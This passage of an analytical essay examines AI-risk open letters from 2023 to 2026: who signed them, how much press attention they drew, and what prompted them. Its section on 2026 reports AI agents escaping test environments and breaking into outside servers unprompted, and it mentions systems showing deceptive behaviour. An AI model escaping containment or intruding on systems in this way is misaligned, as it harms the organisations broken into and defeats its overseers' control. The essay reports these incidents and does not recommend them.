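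The main addition in 2025 was signatories from the political right. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* cited the signature of Johnnie Moore, one of Donald Trump's earliest supporters and advisers, as further evidence of strong concern among the religious right. Transformer disclosed that the institute gives money to its publisher. The signatures of one or two evangelical leaders can't establish what a large religious movement thinks. But none of the first 237 people on the March 2023 list is a religious leader or a conservative broadcaster, so the organisers apparently either didn't seek such names then or couldn't get them.

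### Who signed more than once

Nine people come up in almost every discussion of these letters. Their record on the three main ones is as follows.

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stuart Russell | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Geoffrey Hinton | No | Yes | Yes |
| Steve Wozniak | Yes | No | Yes |
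| Yuval Noah Harari | Yes | No | Yes |
| Elon Musk | Yes | No | No |
| Sam Altman | No | Yes | No |
| Demis Hassabis | No | Yes | No |
| Dario Amodei | No | Yes | No |

Emad Mostaque also signed all three letters, which is unusual for someone who has run a company that trains AI models. He left that company, Stability AI, between the second and third.

A "No" does not necessarily mean a loss of interest. The strength of the demands helps rule out some explanations, since someone who signs a strong demand and then skips a weaker one can't have skipped it for being too strong. Wozniak and Harari signed a call for a halt, did not sign the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which asked for no halt, and then signed a call for a ban. The simplest explanation is that the centre never asked them. Both signed twice for the Future of Life Institute, which evidently had their contact details,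 and the centre had first circulated its text among researchers and laboratories.

Hinton still worked for Google in March 2023, and Fortune reported that he was holding back from criticising any company while it employed him. If his own account is right, that is why he did not sign that month's letter, and the strength of its demand played no part. After he left Google, his name was first on the next list of signatories.

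Altman complained that the pause letter lacked technical detail, but two months later he signed a one-sentence statement that had none, an irony Fortune pointed out. He presumably objected to the pause itself. It is less clear why he, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign in October 2025, because the institute has not said whom it approached. If it did ask them, they probably declined because their companies were trying to build systems that the signers wanted to prohibit.

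Musk's record is the hardest to interpret. He signed the institute's letters of 2015 and March 2023 but neither of the later ones in the table. The extinction statement was milder than the pause letter, so its strength can't have put him off. There was no general objection to it at his company xAI either, since two of its co-founders, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, are on the Center for AI Safety's later list. He may not have been asked, or he may not have wanted to sign alongside Altman, whose name was near the top. By October 2025 he had a competing AI company of his own to protect. Yet in September 2026 he publicly agreed with Amodei's call to slow down, so even in his case the missing signatures are poor evidence that he stopped worrying.

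The two letters of 2023 allow a larger sample than the nine famous people. The first 237 entries on Career Settler's copy of the March list cover 236 people, because one entry is repeated. At least 59 of them, or a quarter, were also on the Center for AI Safety's list on 31 May. By October 2024 the centre's list included another eleven, bringing the share to 30 per cent. The centre's page had a button to show more names, so the true overlap may be slightly higher.

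A quarter is quite a high share, given that a different organisation compiled the second list within ten weeks and asked for something different. The share varied widely by background. Among the first hundred people in March, 13 of the 30 academics in AI and computing had signed again by 31 May, but only 4 of the 25 business people and independents had. All three DeepMind researchers from March (Victoria Krakovna, Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar) signed again, while the one Meta employee did not.

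The other three quarters of the March sample were not necessarily less concerned in May. Some had probably never heard of the new statement before it appeared in the news. Others may have objected to the word "extinction", which is different from thinking a demand too strong. Most of the signers whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed did not expect anything apocalyptic. Two of them, Alan Winfield and Peter Reiner, are among the first 237 signers in March but not among the 690 or so names that the centre displayed in October 2024. Winfield cared about badly paid moderators and careless companies, neither of which the extinction statement mentions. Signers like him look like dropouts in a count but probably aren't. Benjamin Rosman, another interviewee, signed both.

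The record for October 2025 is thinner. Of the 25 signers in Hardin's press release, four are among the first 237 names of March 2023 (Bengio, Russell, Wozniak and Harari). Hinton and Mark Beall, a former director of AI policy at the American defence department, had signed the extinction statement. Six of the 25 had therefore signed before, almost the same proportion as the quarter who carried over from March to May 2023. Including The Elders' letter and the Global Call adds Mary Robinson, Richard Branson and Stephen Fry, for a total of nine. The remaining 16 seem to be mostly new to this kind of text. Of the three patterns, this looks like a change of composition at the front of the list. One would have to compare all 700 or 800 names to know whether the researchers further down the list stayed or left.

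### Did the company leaders withdraw?

Many people have described the coalition as widening beyond the AI field while the leaders of AI companies withdrew from it. Stephen's Lighthouse's *Open letter demands halt to superintelligence development*, a repost from the newsletter The Rundown AI, notes that the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta were all missing from the signatories in October 2025. Some of them had signed a statement on AI risk in May 2023.

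Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed only the May 2023 warning, which bound nobody. They did not sign the March 2023 pause letter or the later text, both of which would have restrained their companies. Their position was therefore consistent, and it looks like a withdrawal only if the count starts in May. Musk is the only leader of a large AI company who signed one demand for restraint and not the next, and he founded his company around the time he signed.

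Leo Gao of OpenAI signed the call for a prohibition, although none of his company's leaders did. He had also signed the extinction statement, and he signed Pacing the Frontier in July 2026. The institute mentions other researchers at the large laboratories among the October signers but does not give their number. There were probably few compared with the 110 or so people at three companies who had signed the extinction statement by October 2024, but this is a guess based on the institute's decision to advertise actors instead.

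The July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, reverses part of this. Nine of the twenty signers its organisers display first also signed the extinction statement: Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah, Jan Leike, John Schulman, Mark Chen, Wojciech Zaremba, Anca Dragan and Dawn Song. That is a higher share of repeat signers than in either of the other comparisons, and the nine include people with real authority over what their companies train. The other eleven, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had apparently not signed in 2023.

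Some of the differences between the lists come from people changing jobs. Dragan and Song signed as Berkeley professors in May 2023 and as executives at Google and Meta in July 2026. In a table of backgrounds, they would move from academics to company staff even if their opinions had not changed. AI companies have hired many academics, so a rise in company signatures and a fall in university signatures could partly reflect the same people changing employers.

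The reversal is also incomplete among chief executives. Of the three from May 2023, only Amodei is on the front page of the July list. OpenAI endorsed the text as a company, which arguably commits Altman more than a signature would. Hassabis is not among the twenty either, but Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher, wrote beside her signature that he had publicly supported the ability to slow down.

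The July demand was also weaker than the October 2025 one because it concerned only the means of slowing AI development, and Amodei still rejects a pause. The companies' leaders had therefore moved beyond the extinction statement towards a policy that might one day restrain them, but they still did not support the pause or the prohibition they had earlier declined to sign.

The July letter did not bring back the mix of signatories from May 2023, when Hinton, Bengio and the three chief executives signed the same statement. The organisers of Pacing the Frontier invited only company staff, so the absence of Bengio and Russell is not evidence of their views. The Future of Life Institute had meanwhile collected signatures from bishops' advisers, admirals and broadcasters for a text that the executives avoided. The wider public coalition and the returning company leaders therefore signed separate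 letters with different demands, and Gao is one of the few people known to have signed both.

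## How much press and public attention each letter drew

Most people who heard about these letters saw a headline or a few minutes of television and never looked at a list of signers, so each letter's reach depended on news editors as well as organisers. News coverage is also much harder to count than signatures.

### Five measures of attention

The simplest measure is the number of articles about a letter, but this depends on how many outlets one searches and rises whenever newspapers write more about AI in general. The letter's share of all AI coverage corrects for that general increase. Prominence is whether the letter appears on the front page or in a headline rather than deep in an article. Duration is the number of days until coverage falls to a set fraction of its peak, such as a tenth. Search interest, or how often people look up a subject, comes closest to measuring the public's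 own reaction.

Several researchers have measured the first two for AI coverage or AI risk as a whole, but their totals cover half a year or more, which is too long to isolate a single letter. For individual letters, organisers tend to offer lists of outlets. The Future of Life Institute claimed worldwide coverage for the October 2025 statement and named the Associated Press, Fox, CNBC, CBS, The Guardian and the Washington Post. The list shows that coverage was broad, but an organiser has no reason to mention the outlets that ignored a letter, and without a count of articles nobody can compare the list with one for March 2023. A fair comparison would need the same outlets and the same number of days after each launch.

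The number of results a search engine displays is not a reliable measure of press coverage, because researchers who start with a search have to discard most of what they find. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) retrieved 15,539 articles and kept 5,846. They removed thousands of near-copies, and thousands more in which the term appeared only in the web page's code. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 921,057 links from six countries, of which only 178,172 came from sites on a vetted list of news sources. A count of search results for "AI pause letter" would include the same kinds of duplicates, false matches and unvetted sites.

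### Before and after ChatGPT

To study what the general public reads, Ryazanov and colleagues took a ranking of the 25 most visited English-language news sites and dropped those that require a subscription. That left eighteen sites (eight American, five British and five Indian), ranging from the BBC and CNN to the Daily Mail and People. They collected articles from 31 May 2022 to 31 May 2023, six months on either side of OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT on 30 November.

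These sites published an average of 132 articles on AI a month before the launch and 842 a month after it, more than six times as many. The researchers' summary gives a tenfold rise, which their monthly averages don't support. Some of the growth may come from the researchers' use of Google to find the articles, because it seems to favour recent pages. Only about 1 per cent of the Fox News articles date from the first six months, which may be due as much to the search as to Fox's coverage. The researchers thought the bias too small to spoil the results, and a sixfold rise leaves a lot of room for error.

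Raw article counts mislead because AI coverage rose. Thirty articles about a letter would have doubled a normal week's AI coverage on these sites in the autumn of 2022, but would have added only about a sixth by the spring of 2023.

The researchers also measured how the tone changed, using software that labels the kinds of situation each sentence describes. Warnings, which the software identifies from words such as "warn" and "warning", made up about three times as large a share of the labelled situations after ChatGPT's release as before. The number of sentences about AI also grew roughly sevenfold, so the sites must have printed something like twenty times as many warnings.

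Use of other danger-related words grew less sharply. The share of articles with at least one danger-related expression rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent, and the number of such articles rose from about 50 a month to about 377. If the share had stayed the same, growth in coverage alone would have raised the number to about 317. Roughly four fifths of the increase therefore came from more coverage of AI overall, and a fifth from a more anxious tone.

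A sentence containing danger words doesn't always describe a danger from AI. It may, for example, describe a hospital using AI to fight a disease. Two of the researchers therefore read 400 such sentences, half from before ChatGPT and half from after. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two thirds of the later ones. Much of the growth came from specific abuses such as fraud and cheating in exams. The share about broad or unspecified threats, the category closest to the subject of the letters, about doubled, to between 28 and 31 per cent.

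The study can't show whether the pause letter caused any of this. The letter came out four months into the second period, and the study doesn't separate the nine weeks of coverage that followed from the coverage before it. The warnings may just as well have come from police forces worried about scams, or from artists, who appear in the researchers' example. The extinction statement appeared on 30 May 2023, the day before the data end, so the study covers almost none of its effect on the press.

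*Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025), a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, examines British articles about AI as a threat to human existence, in a collection that ends on the day of the extinction statement. It cites a study by Roe and Perkins, who sorted British headlines from the first five months of 2023 by theme. The largest group (248 headlines, or 37 per cent) dealt with "impending danger". British newspapers were therefore already printing many frightening headlines when the extinction statement appeared. The statement probably attracted less attention than it would have a year earlier, though it may have attracted more if editors had learnt by then that such stories sell.

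Horváthová also found in a pilot study that one event can dominate the headlines for several months, so she lengthened the period she studied. If that applies to the letters, the pause letter was probably still in the news when the extinction statement came out nine weeks later, and it would be hard to separate the attention each drew, even with daily figures.

### Ten years of the Wall Street Journal

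Shen (2026) tracked press coverage over a longer period in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, a study of whether news about AI risk affects the returns on American shares. Shen searched 387,051 articles that The Wall Street Journal published between 2016 and 2025 and found 7,787 on AI risk. Their share of the newspaper's articles rose about twenty-five-fold, from 0.31 per cent in 2016 to 7.70 per cent in 2025.

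Shen gives exact figures only for those two years. He or she plots the 2023 and 2024 values on a chart without giving numbers, and writes only that the rise was particularly sharp after 2022. The series shows that attention was far higher in 2025 than before ChatGPT, but not how much each year's letters contributed from 2023 to 2025.

The definition of risk is very broad. An article qualifies if it contains at least one of 33 terms for AI, such as "chatbot" or "machine learning", and at least one of 139 words related to risk or uncertainty, such as "fear", "crisis", "doubt" or "worry". The AI term and the risk word don't have to be connected. Shen mentions an article on Harvard's endowment that qualified because it described threats to university funding and quoted a phrase about the beneficial use of AI.

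To see how serious this problem was, Shen had software group the articles into 18 topics, then checked the 20 most typical articles in each for a real discussion of harm from AI. In total, 165 of the 360 articles had one, or 46 per cent. These articles were not a random sample, so the proportion among all 7,787 may differ. If it were similar, the 7.70 per cent for 2025 would fall to about 3.5 per cent, which would still be a large share of a general business newspaper and larger than the unadjusted share in 2016.

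Few of these articles seem to be about losing control of AI. Shen sorted the topics into seven kinds of risk from an existing catalogue, and only four received any weight: privacy and security, misinformation, deliberate misuse, and social and environmental harm. The category that includes AI systems pursuing goals of their own received none. This is partly because the method compares each topic's vocabulary with a short definition and ignores weak matches. The newspaper certainly covered the subject, since one headline Shen quotes mentions a "Godfather of AI" and his fear of human extinction. Probably there were too few such articles to form a topic, or the software grouped them under misuse with other chatbot stories.

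Shen also traced the months of heaviest coverage to events such as the EU's AI Act, the White House's executive order on AI and the Bletchley Declaration. The largest peaks in the social and environmental category, in 2024 and 2025, came from coverage of data centres' use of electricity and water and the few permanent jobs they create. No open letter appears among the events Shen discusses. An increase in this kind of "AI risk" coverage is consistent with more people worrying about AI, but many of them may be worried about its effect on their electricity bills.

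### Extinction among the other dangers

Two scholars, one a specialist in ancient ideas of the apocalypse and the other in press coverage, studied every article in The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post from 1980 to 2023 that used "apocalypse" or "apocalyptic". They reported in The Conversation that, leaving out religion and entertainment, 9,380 of these articles mentioned nuclear war, disease, climate change or AI. Nuclear war dominated until the end of the Cold War, and climate change dominated by the 2010s. AI was practically absent until 2015, but in 2023 it appeared for the first time in more of these articles than nuclear war did.

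The spike in articles linking AI to the apocalypse is the best evidence that fear of catastrophe, and not only interest in chatbots, entered the leading American newspapers in the year of the two big letters. It is less striking than it sounds, because nuclear war was by then no longer the main apocalyptic subject, and the scholars don't claim that AI had overtaken climate change or disease. The count would also include articles that mocked the idea of an AI apocalypse. COVID-19 had produced a similar spike, with almost three times as many articles linking disease to the apocalypse in four years as in the whole previous decade. The series ends in December 2023, so it can't show whether AI's spike outlasted the year.

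In Sweden, by contrast, newspaper opinion pieces about AI focused more often on short-term risks than on long-term ones. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined opinion pieces published in leading Swedish newspapers between 2000 and October 2023. A search for "AI" and similar terms produced 318 articles, of which 74 were really about the subject. Three native speakers classified these by their main argument. They found 31 articles on short-term risks, defined as concrete problems here and now, and 11 on long-term risks, defined as hypothetical scenarios or threats to human existence. The main argument of the other 32 did not involve risk.

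Articles about short-term risks also multiplied faster after ChatGPT. At least in Sweden, Bruinsma and colleagues' count did not match their opening observation that the media had concentrated on long-term risks and extinction since the pause letter. Perhaps the extinction debate was mostly American, or perhaps people remember frightening articles better.

The long-term articles also came from a narrow group. Academics wrote eight of the eleven, and academics and people in industry wrote another two together. No politicians, non-profit representatives or computer scientists wrote any. One mathematician wrote all four of the articles by mathematicians, and in a country this small, one professor can noticeably change the figures.

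The Swedish argument also started before the pause letter. On 18 February 2023 the newspaper Göteborgs-Posten printed an article accusing the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette, and six days later it printed another under a title saying that scare stories about AI were hiding the real problems. The letter's critics in America made the same complaint five weeks later. One of the researchers, Moa Johansson, had co-written the second article, so a colleague classified it.

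Allaham and colleagues extend the evidence to October 2024, using news sites in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used a language model to identify the harms each article described, and sorted them with the same catalogue of risks that Shen used. Social and environmental harm ranked first overall. Left-leaning American outlets put most emphasis on that category, and right-leaning ones on deliberate misuse. This fits the results for the Wall Street Journal, and suggests that a letter about losing control of AI competed for space with more familiar worries almost everywhere.

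Some critics think coverage of extinction was excessive and readers tired of it. In Techdirt's *2024* (2024), the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who runs the newsletter AI Panic, named the two letters of 2023 among the key moments of a panic that had "reached a peak and then fell down". Her evidence is political, mainly the regrets of an architect of the EU's AI Act and the veto of California's SB 1047, and she doesn't count articles. One reader replied that the panic was, if anything, higher than before. The Wall Street Journal figures can't settle this, because talk of extinction may have faded while articles on jobs, fraud and data centres increased.

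### What searches can and cannot show

Google Trends, the usual source for search interest, scores searches relative to the busiest moment in the chosen period and region, which it sets to 100, and does not publish the number of searches. If a later event attracts more searches, the scores for earlier events fall even though the number of searches for them has not changed. Ryazanov and colleagues concluded from Google Trends that interest after ChatGPT was several orders of magnitude above the previous year's, but a scale from 0 to 100 can hardly show more than a hundredfold difference.

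Search data can mislead, as it did in the summer of 2025. Search interest in "AI risk" and "AI safety" jumped on 5 June, stayed high until 1 August, and dropped back the next day to the slow growth of the months before. None of the big public letters came out in that period. The European Commission opened a consultation on its rules for high-risk AI systems on 6 June, but that was a day after the jump, and a consultation lasting about six weeks would have ended in mid-July.

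Real worry rarely starts and stops as abruptly as these searches did. Automated searches, or a change in how Google samples or classifies searches, seem more likely to me than millions of people losing interest overnight, though this is a guess. Whatever the cause, using these terms to compare the letters would be misleading. The Shanghai statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, released in late July, would seem to have drawn great public interest, and the call to prohibit superintelligence three months later would look minor by comparison, even though hardly anything had happened that summer.

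Choosing a search term is just as difficult. People curious about the March letter might have typed "AI pause" or "Elon Musk AI letter", while in May they might have typed "AI extinction" and in October 2025 perhaps "Prince Harry AI". No single phrase covers all three letters, and a broad one such as "AI safety" also picks up searches by students looking for courses and jobs.

### Three launches in the headlines

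Headlines allow a rougher comparison. The next table sorts twenty news headlines by their opening words, all from the days around the three launches. The sample is neither random nor balanced, with only three headlines for May 2023, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Headline opens with | March 2023 | May 2023 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named people from technology | 2 | 1 | 0 |
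| An unnamed group of signers or experts | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Royals or entertainers, alone or with others | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| The letter, its organiser or its demand | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| The danger | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 3 | 10 |

The prominent names on the March 2023 letter were Musk, Wozniak and Bengio. The only entertainer among them was Ja Rule, whose signature somebody had forged. Coverage then turned to the letter itself. Vice called it "a Huge Mess", and Asia Business Daily led with the letter and the fake signatures. Many readers must have learnt about the demand for a pause and the fake signatures on the same day, which probably hurt the letter's case.

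The extinction statement had the most alarming headlines. Roose's article opened with the risk of extinction, and the Los Angeles Times reported that AI leaders were warning of it. The statement contained nothing else to report. Its signatories also drew attention to the warning, because an executive who fears his own product is more newsworthy than a worried professor. Critics in the press soon questioned the executives' motives, and some suspected that they were advertising.

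Fortune's headlines opened with a famous name at all three launches: Musk and Wozniak in March 2023, Sam Altman in May 2023, and the royal couple in October 2025. The Decoder, a specialist site, went from naming Musk, Wozniak and Bengio to "The AI Pause group is back with another warning". That sounds a little weary, and one would expect the journalists who follow AI most closely to grow weary if concern fades, but this is only one headline.

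Judging by the headlines' opening words, the press reported the October 2025 letter mostly as a story about celebrities, since six of the ten headlines began with royals or entertainers. But at least five of those six also stated the letter's demand. Readers could learn from Bloomberg's headline alone that Prince Harry and Geoffrey Hinton wanted a ban on superintelligence. That is a fair summary of the text, but it gives no reason for the ban, and neither did AFP's or Transformer's headlines. The Daily Beast's headline did, with a warning from the "Godfathers of AI" about human extinction.

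Television may have gone further into the substance. In a Fox clip that the institute shared on launch day, the speakers called "controllable" the key word and worried that the technology could "fly off the handle". The institute presumably chose a clip that suited it. But Allaham and colleagues found that right-leaning American outlets mostly wrote about malicious people misusing AI, so a discussion on Fox of machines that nobody can control was probably new to some viewers. The signatures of Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck probably helped draw this audience's attention.

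Including celebrities was also a sensible way for the organisers to reach people who don't follow AI. In the year that Ryazanov and colleagues studied, People published 66 articles mentioning AI, the fewest of the eighteen sites, and only one of those articles mentioned ChatGPT. A magazine like that has much more reason to cover a statement signed by the Duke and Duchess of Sussex than one signed only by computer scientists.

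## Whether new AI models set off the letters

If concern resets with each advance in AI, letters should appear soon after companies release important new models. The table below tests this with five models, though the choice is partly a matter of judgment: GPT-4 (14 March 2023); GPT-4o, which could hold a spoken conversation (13 May 2024); o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering (12 September 2024); DeepSeek-R1, a cheap Chinese rival to o1 (20 January 2025); and GPT-5 (7 August 2025). Adding more models would shorten the gaps between releases and letters without explaining any more. For example, Google announced Gemini 1.5 on 15 February 2024, the day The Elders published their letter, but this group of former presidents was very unlikely to be reacting to it.

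| Letter | Made public | Last of the five releases before it | Gap in days | Stated reason or obvious occasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | 28 March 2023 | GPT-4 | 14 | GPT-4 and the race since ChatGPT |
| Extinction statement | 30 May 2023 | GPT-4 | 77 | Experts who worried but kept quiet |
| Ditchley statement | 31 October 2023 | GPT-4 | 231 | British summit the next day |
| The Elders' letter | 15 February 2024 | GPT-4 | 338 | Munich Security Conference |
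| A Right to Warn | 4 June 2024 | GPT-4o | 22 | OpenAI's contracts with departing staff |
| Letter on SB 1047 | 9 September 2024 | GPT-4o | 119 | Governor's deadline for deciding on the bill |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | 22 September 2025 | GPT-5 | 46 | UN anniversary meeting |
| Statement on Superintelligence | 22 October 2025 | GPT-5 | 76 | Companies' plans to build superintelligence |
| Pacing the Frontier | 28 July 2026 | Releases weeks apart | – | Automation of AI research |
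| Scientists' letter | 13 October 2026 | Releases weeks apart | – | Break-ins by AI models under test |

The table gives no gaps for 2026 because releases had become so frequent. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote beside his signature on *Pacing the Frontier* that, at the current pace, models with much greater potential for harm would arrive "every couple of weeks". At that rate, any letter would come two weeks or less after a release, whatever prompted the letter.

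Two of the eight earlier letters came within 30 days of a release, about what one would expect by chance. The 30-day periods after the five releases cover 150 of the 953 days between GPT-4 and the superintelligence statement, or 16 per cent. If eight letters were spread at random over the 953 days, an average of 1.3 would fall within 30 days of a release, and at least two would do so about 37 per cent of the time. The calculation is crude, since the letters influenced one another and the choice of 30 days is arbitrary. Still, the dates alone can't show that releases set off letters, so the reasons people gave matter more.

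### GPT-4 and the pause letter

The pause letter is the clearest case. The Future of Life Institute dated it eight days after the release of GPT-4, and it became public six days later. Max Tegmark explained his thinking that September in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023). Three years earlier, he said, most experts had thought that a machine with that command of language and common knowledge was decades away, "and then GPT-4 gave us that". He also believed that many people were anxious but kept quiet for fear of looking like Luddites, and he wanted to make them feel safe discussing a slowdown.

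Some signers gave similar reasons. Bengio wrote in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier, and that an "unexpected acceleration" had changed his mind. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Wired that people had barely had time to explore ChatGPT before OpenAI upgraded it with GPT-4. He signed although he was not personally worried about existential dangers. Another signer, an engineer who had been using GPT-4 since its release, considered it a major worry.

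These people became more worried because AI had advanced, as a reset requires, but they were reacting to more than one model. More than 100 million people were using ChatGPT by January 2023, and in February a Microsoft chatbot told a journalist to leave his wife, as Murray (2023) recalls. Bengio thought competition since ChatGPT might drive companies to abandon their habits of openness. The Future of Life Institute complained in its newsletter that laboratories were cutting ethics and safety staff while trying to build human-level AI. A letter might well have appeared that spring even without GPT-4, with another model as the limit.

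The Future of Life Institute doesn't seem to have said when it began drafting the letter. It probably settled the final wording of the demand after GPT-4's release, because an unreleased model would have been an odd choice of limit. But several details suggest that work began earlier. The institute built its argument on a remark from an OpenAI essay of 24 February, 18 days before GPT-4 came out. Struckman and Kupiec wrote that the institute had hundreds of prominent signatures weeks before publication, yet GPT-4 was only two weeks old when the letter was published. The letter is dated eight days after GPT-4's release, which is also a short time to consult Bengio, Russell and the heads of several non-profits and agree on a text.

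The letter's text shows some signs of haste. Wired's *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* first quoted a version that asked laboratories to stop training GPT-5, which OpenAI said it was not training. Wired later corrected its story to match the final letter. Most likely, the institute was already planning some kind of appeal in late February or early March, and GPT-4 then prompted the letter and became the limit it proposed. This is an inference that a dated draft could overturn.

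Elon Musk's new AI company made some people suspect a commercial reason for the letter's timing. Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter, and called the idea that Musk was trying to slow the competition "quite hilarious" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

### The letters between May 2023 and October 2025

Hinton's departure from Google became public on 1 May 2023, 29 days before the extinction statement. In its newsletter on the statement, the Center for AI Safety named no model as the reason for it, but it did quote Hinton. He had once thought AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away, and changed his mind as AI systems improved, so progress in AI contributed to the statement indirectly. Leaving Google also made it easier for him to sign.

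Altman's Senate testimony on 16 May came too late to have inspired the statement, since the centre needed time to circulate it and collect 350 names. The testimony probably made signing easier, because he had already discussed the dangers of AI in public. The pause letter may have helped bring about the hearing. Tegmark said the letter had made politicians comfortable enough to ask questions about AI, and mentioned the Senate's hearings as a result, though he had an obvious interest in thinking so. If he was even partly right, the hearing that seems to explain the May statement was partly a result of the March letter.

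The employees' letter of June 2024 shows why a short gap between a model's launch and a letter is weak evidence that the launch prompted the letter. It came 22 days after the launch of GPT-4o, but its signers wanted the freedom to criticise their employers. Within two days of the launch, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, announced they were leaving. Later that week the press revealed contract terms that put departing employees' shares at risk. These events explain the letter much better than the launch does, though the launch may have added to the resentment, since Leike complained publicly that safety had taken second place to products.

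The employees who supported SB 1047 had to write before California's governor decided on the bill. Their letter came out in September 2024, three days before OpenAI released o1.

The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines launched it in autumn 2025 at the opening of the UN's high-level week in New York, where they could find the governments they wanted to persuade. They cited a trend as their concern, writing that some advanced systems had already shown deceptive and harmful behaviour while people were giving them more autonomy, according to Briefly's *AI experts urge UN to draw red lines around the tech*.

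Companies' public statements about superintelligence best explain the October statement. Its preamble pointed to leading companies that were trying to build superintelligence within "the coming decade", in The Decoder's words. This ambition had become much more public that summer. Altman had called OpenAI a superintelligence research company in June, and Meta had set up a division named Superintelligence Labs. The signers were therefore responding to company announcements and did not need a new model to prompt them.

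Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September, 36 days before the statement. They argued that governments should stop the development of superintelligence, so the book probably prepared some readers for the statement's demand. But the statement does not mention the book, and the Future of Life Institute must have started work well before the book came out, because it had recruited more than 700 people and, as Fortune (2025) noted, commissioned polling to accompany the statement.

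### Releases that drew no letter

Of the five releases, only GPT-4 seems to have led to a large collective warning about the new model or what it could do. OpenAI rated o1 as riskier than its earlier models for help with chemical and biological weapons, the kind of danger that the employees had named to the governor three days before. The next large open letter of general warning came more than a year after o1. The International Dialogues on AI Safety published statements in the meantime, but these came from meetings that the organisers had scheduled in advance.

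DeepSeek-R1 caused more alarm than most new models, but much of it was about competition. Investors wiped nearly $600 billion off the value of the chip-maker Nvidia in one day, and American politicians took R1 as proof that China was catching up. People who fear falling behind a rival are unlikely to ask their own side to slow down. R1 also came out on the day Donald Trump returned to office and revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which made it a bad time to ask Washington for restraint. The next large letter came eight months later.

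GPT-5 disappointed many users, who had expected a bigger improvement. The Global Call followed 46 days later, but its organisers would have gone to the UN that week even if GPT-5 had not been released.

A new model is therefore not enough to produce a letter. The lack of letters after these launches could mean that people had grown used to new models, or that a launch seldom gives organisers anything to ask for. GPT-4 was unusual because the institute could use it to define a limit that ordinary readers understood. A call in 2025 to halt work on models more powerful than GPT-5 would have invited the reply that the world had ignored the same request about GPT-4.

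### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 many experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that nobody had told the agents to do this, and that they were loose on the internet for several days before OpenAI realised. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations from supposedly sealed test environments, in one case as early as April. The damage seems to have been limited.

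*Pacing the Frontier* appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, but the breach probably did not prompt it. The signers don't mention the breach in their statement, and give the prospect of automated AI research as their reason. When it was published, 1,134 people had signed, including staff at the smaller companies Thinking Machines and Inherent, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Organisers could hardly have written a text, cleared it with senior people at several rival companies and collected all those signatures in seven days. The breach may still have persuaded some people to sign at the last moment.

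The signers' comments mostly describe a series of advances. Stephanie Chan of Google said she had been surprised every few months, however often she revised her predictions. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI wrote that in four years people had gone from their first experience of an AI that understood language to AI making breakthroughs at the frontier of mathematics. Dawn Song of Meta cited her own tests, in which AI agents found and exploited weaknesses in real software. These comments are good evidence that progress in AI was making insiders more worried. But insiders see models before the public does, so release dates are the wrong dates to compare with the timing of their letters.

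On 27 August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, issued a different appeal, calling for a global effort on cyber defence. The signatories included two of the developers whose models had escaped. *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) quotes their warning of "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses". *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that they wanted leaders to make defence against AI-enabled hacking an immediate priority and to repair existing weaknesses. This appeal is hard to count with the other letters because it asked potential victims to prepare and did not ask the developers to hold anything back.

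Fears about models breaking out of isolation during tests directly prompted the scientists' letter of October 2026, according to a University of Toronto professor quoted in iXBT's *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026). In the text quoted by dpa-AFX, the signers cite "high-profile security failures" that several organisations had disclosed. They warned that later failures would do far more damage unless developers changed their practices.

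Even so, the scientists published the letter twelve weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. By then Anthropic, Meta and Google had also reported incidents, and several leading companies had joined a voluntary safety agreement at the White House. iXBT reports that the scientists thought voluntary measures insufficient. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was discussing an international council on technological stability. The letter therefore followed a reported incident and came at a time when governments might listen.

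The response was different in November, when a mathematician at Anthropic said he believed he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, by working with Claude. Nobody had verified the proof when Common Dreams described the reaction, which consisted of an essay by Meta's head of AI and demands from politicians and researchers. Common Dreams reported no new collective letter, but people who wanted to sign something could already sign Team Human's pledge.

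### Organisers' calendars

Four of the ten letters in the table were timed to political dates: a summit, a security conference, a governor's deadline and a UN meeting. Organisers often publish when the person they want to persuade is about to make a decision or is at least present. The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the clearest example. Tsinghua University lists five of these meetings, from Oxfordshire in 2023 to London in 2026, and each produced a statement because the participants had travelled there to write one.

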